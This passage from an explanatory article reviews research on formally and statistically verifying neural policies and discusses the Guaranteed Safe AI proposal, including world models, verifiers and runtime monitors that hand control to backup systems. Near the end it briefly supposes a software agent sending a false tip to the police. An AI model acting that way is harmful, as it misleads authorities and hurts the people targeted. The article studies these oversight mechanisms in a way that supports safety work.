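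They also made the policy easier to analyse by replacing the part that uses the image to estimate distance. The replacement was less accurate, with an average error of 0.384 metres compared with 0.166 for the original, but in about 10 GPU-hours they could prove 120 cells safe with it and only 10 with the original. The proofs for the colour version therefore cover a less accurate policy than the one its designers released.

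All the training images came from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee that their learned camera matches a real one, so the proofs apply to the real car only as far as the two cameras' images match.

### Which parts of the image have to be right?

Geng and colleagues removed the variation, so their learned camera always produces the same image for the same state. They argue that a GAN's noise forces the analysis to consider images the real camera would never produce. The limits they computed on how safely the system behaves were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, their model cannot represent changes in lighting. They expect it to perform poorly where lighting varies a lot, so it suits a fixed indoor scene better than a road.

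They also recognised that the learned camera only has to be accurate where the policy is sensitive. They found these places with saliency maps like the ones used for the Atari agents. During training, they weighted errors there more heavily and added a penalty whenever the artificial image led to a different action than the original image did.

In MountainCar, a standard task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, this penalty raised the average image error slightly, from 0.0023 to 0.0029, but reduced the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. With the penalty, the car's path differed from its path with the original camera by 0.07% of the state range, compared with 3.05% without it. Judging the learned cameras by their images alone would therefore have favored the one that reproduced the car's behavior less accurately.

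Understanding the policy can reduce how much someone has to know about the environment. For example, no one would need a camera model to predict the effects of a policy that braked constantly. But a learned camera model tuned to one policy may be wrong for another that uses different parts of the image. Geng and colleagues warn that with a very large penalty, the model fits the policy instead of the camera.

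The gain was much smaller for the braking car. Its path still differed from the original by 4.45% of the state range, compared with 5.26% for the GAN. The "original" camera was itself a set of stored simulator images, and the researchers used the one with the nearest distance.

In this test, the image doesn't show how strong the brakes are or how fast the car slows without them. Geng and colleagues gave each of these quantities a range instead of an exact value. After 800 seconds of computing, their method left 55.55% of the starting states undecided, even though the analysis covered only two seconds of driving. Across their four tasks, the images and the policy's response to them caused 67% to 78% of the unnecessary width in the computed sets, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

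### Are the models inside successful agents accurate?

Some agents already contain a learned model of their environment, which forecasters might be able to use instead of building their own. One kind, a latent world model, compresses observations into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after each action. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested whether three leading designs, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, predict correctly in simple simulated tasks with known equations.

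Each model received the start of a run and the full list of actions, then predicted the rest. Its score measured how closely its predicted numbers matched those it computed from what really happened, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright, TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% after ten steps when it received exact positions and speeds. When it received images, it scored 29.6% but could still do the task.

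Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned to choose actions and estimate rewards, and had it plan using only its predictions. Performance dropped sharply in the two image-based tasks where the predictions were poor, because the removed parts had been compensating for a bad model. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, success was unrelated to the accuracy of its predictions 30 steps ahead.

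Part of the problem is that a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. When the researchers also supplied the speeds, TD-MPC2's ten-step score in CartPole rose to 80.8%. LeWM, which learns to predict without any reward, scored 96.7% from images alone. But it can act only by planning with its predictions, and it failed at the task, probably because swinging the pole up takes a much longer plan than ten steps. A high prediction score may therefore still be too low for a particular use.

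These results are consistent with the theorem about recovering dynamics from a policy, which applies only to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. They also mean that an agent's success doesn't prove its internal model can fill a gap in an observer's knowledge. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples and don't claim that every latent world model fails this way.

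### From simulation to real robots

When proofs are infeasible, researchers can estimate a failure probability from many simulated runs. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) does this for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor drone, then tries the policies on real hardware.

The method begins with a small region of starting states in which a simple controller is provably safe, assuming simplified linear equations. It trains a network for that region and tests it on randomly drawn scenarios. Each scenario includes a starting state and, in one version of the method, random noise in the sensors and motors. If the network breaks a safety limit in any scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set and tries again. Otherwise, it enlarges the region and repeats the process. The final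 regions were 6.14 times the original size for the cart and 224 times for the drone.

For each final policy, Curcio and colleagues can state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation. If the true rate were above 1%, the probability of running 459 tests without a violation would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. They don't need to inspect the network or write down its environment's equations, as long as the simulator is accurate. The evidence is weaker if the method tests many unsafe policies, because each one has up to a 1% chance of passing.

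The 1% is also an average over scenarios drawn evenly from the region. If the failures are concentrated in one corner and the real drone usually starts there, it could fail most of the time without contradicting the result. Policies in the same comparison that were trained with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method, broke the cart's limits in 13.66% of scenarios from the original starting region and 20.20% from an enlarged one. Even if the real starting states match those assumed, a 1% failure rate allows up to a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 flights.

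Before flying the real drone, Curcio and colleagues compared three controllers in the manufacturer's detailed simulator: the simple one with the mathematical proof, a network trained without noise, and a network trained with it. All three did about equally well. On the real drone, the simple controller was slower than the networks, and it failed when the researchers switched on a powerful fan. Its proof covered only the effects included in the linear equations. Both networks handled the fan, and the one trained with noise followed the course most closely.

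This is encouraging, but the 99% statement didn't predict it, because the tested scenarios included sensor and motor noise but no wind from a fan. The detailed simulator hadn't predicted the differences between the controllers either. Networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the same kind of test on the small region, couldn't complete the drone's course even in that simulator. Curcio and colleagues suggest treating the size of the verified region as a sign that a policy is ready for real use. They support this with a small number of trials on two machines and leave a firmer link between the statistics and the real world to future work.

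### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to advanced AI in general. An AI system's outputs would have to pass a check before they could affect the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, describes three components of this check. A world model predicts the effects of each output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

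For the braking car, the specification would state the rule about collisions, and the world model would describe the camera, the brakes, the road, the starting situations and the other drivers. The proposal therefore bases its predictions of effects on both the network and the world model, and it requires developers to write down their assumptions about the environment, where other people can dispute them.

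According to the defence, the guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Instead of proving that something never happens, such as two machines running at the same time, a proof can show that an event's probability stays below a limit, such as a 1% chance that a component gets hotter than 15°C. A weaker guarantee shows only that an estimate would become trustworthy with enough computation. The defence also suggests verifying a system for a limited period, after which the system has to pass verification again or shut down.

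### Could anyone build and check such a world model?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers proved that certain bugs could not make the software fail on the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites one analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

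The environments that matter most for advanced AI are harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, Dickson argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of its initial state, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. For a chatbot's answer, it isn't clear which people to model, since the user could post the answer anywhere.

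In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because its supporters now have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. The learned cameras illustrate the objection. Their builders could prove a lot about the car with the learned camera, but had only measurements of similarity to connect that camera with the original images.

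A model can be conservative instead of exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the temperature or has complete data about the starting state. This answers Dickson's demand for complete measurements, but caution also limits what can be proved. Suppose the car's model has to allow for ice, on which full braking reduces speed by only 1 metre per second every second. The rule of braking at 30 metres is then provably safe only up to about 7.7 metres per second. Someone also has to establish that the model's limits are true. Engineers can measure brakes on ice, but nobody has a comparable limit on what strangers will do with a chatbot's answer.

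Another reply is to ask narrower questions. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that supporters of verification had proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make listed pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list doesn't require a model of the human body, but it won't catch a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. In another comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter adds that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that physicists already know the basic laws governing everyday matter. The first point fits the evidence from the braking car, where a simpler network allowed many more proofs. Knowing the basic laws helps much less, because nobody can use them to compute how a human body will behave.

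Another part of the defence is to monitor the assumptions while the system is running. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two differ too much, it switches control to a simpler, more cautious backup system. Developers then only have to prove in advance that, for the next step or two, the main system will stay in states from which the backup can recover.

Whether monitoring helps depends on when the mistake becomes visible. If the car first uses its worn brakes 30 metres from the obstacle, a monitor will quickly detect that it is slowing too little, but the backup can only brake fully, and the car needs 38.2 metres to stop. If the car tests its brakes lightly at 60 metres, the same monitor detects the problem early enough for the car to stop. A software agent that sends a false tip to the police has no such margin, so its monitor would have to detect that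 the website is real before the agent submits the form.
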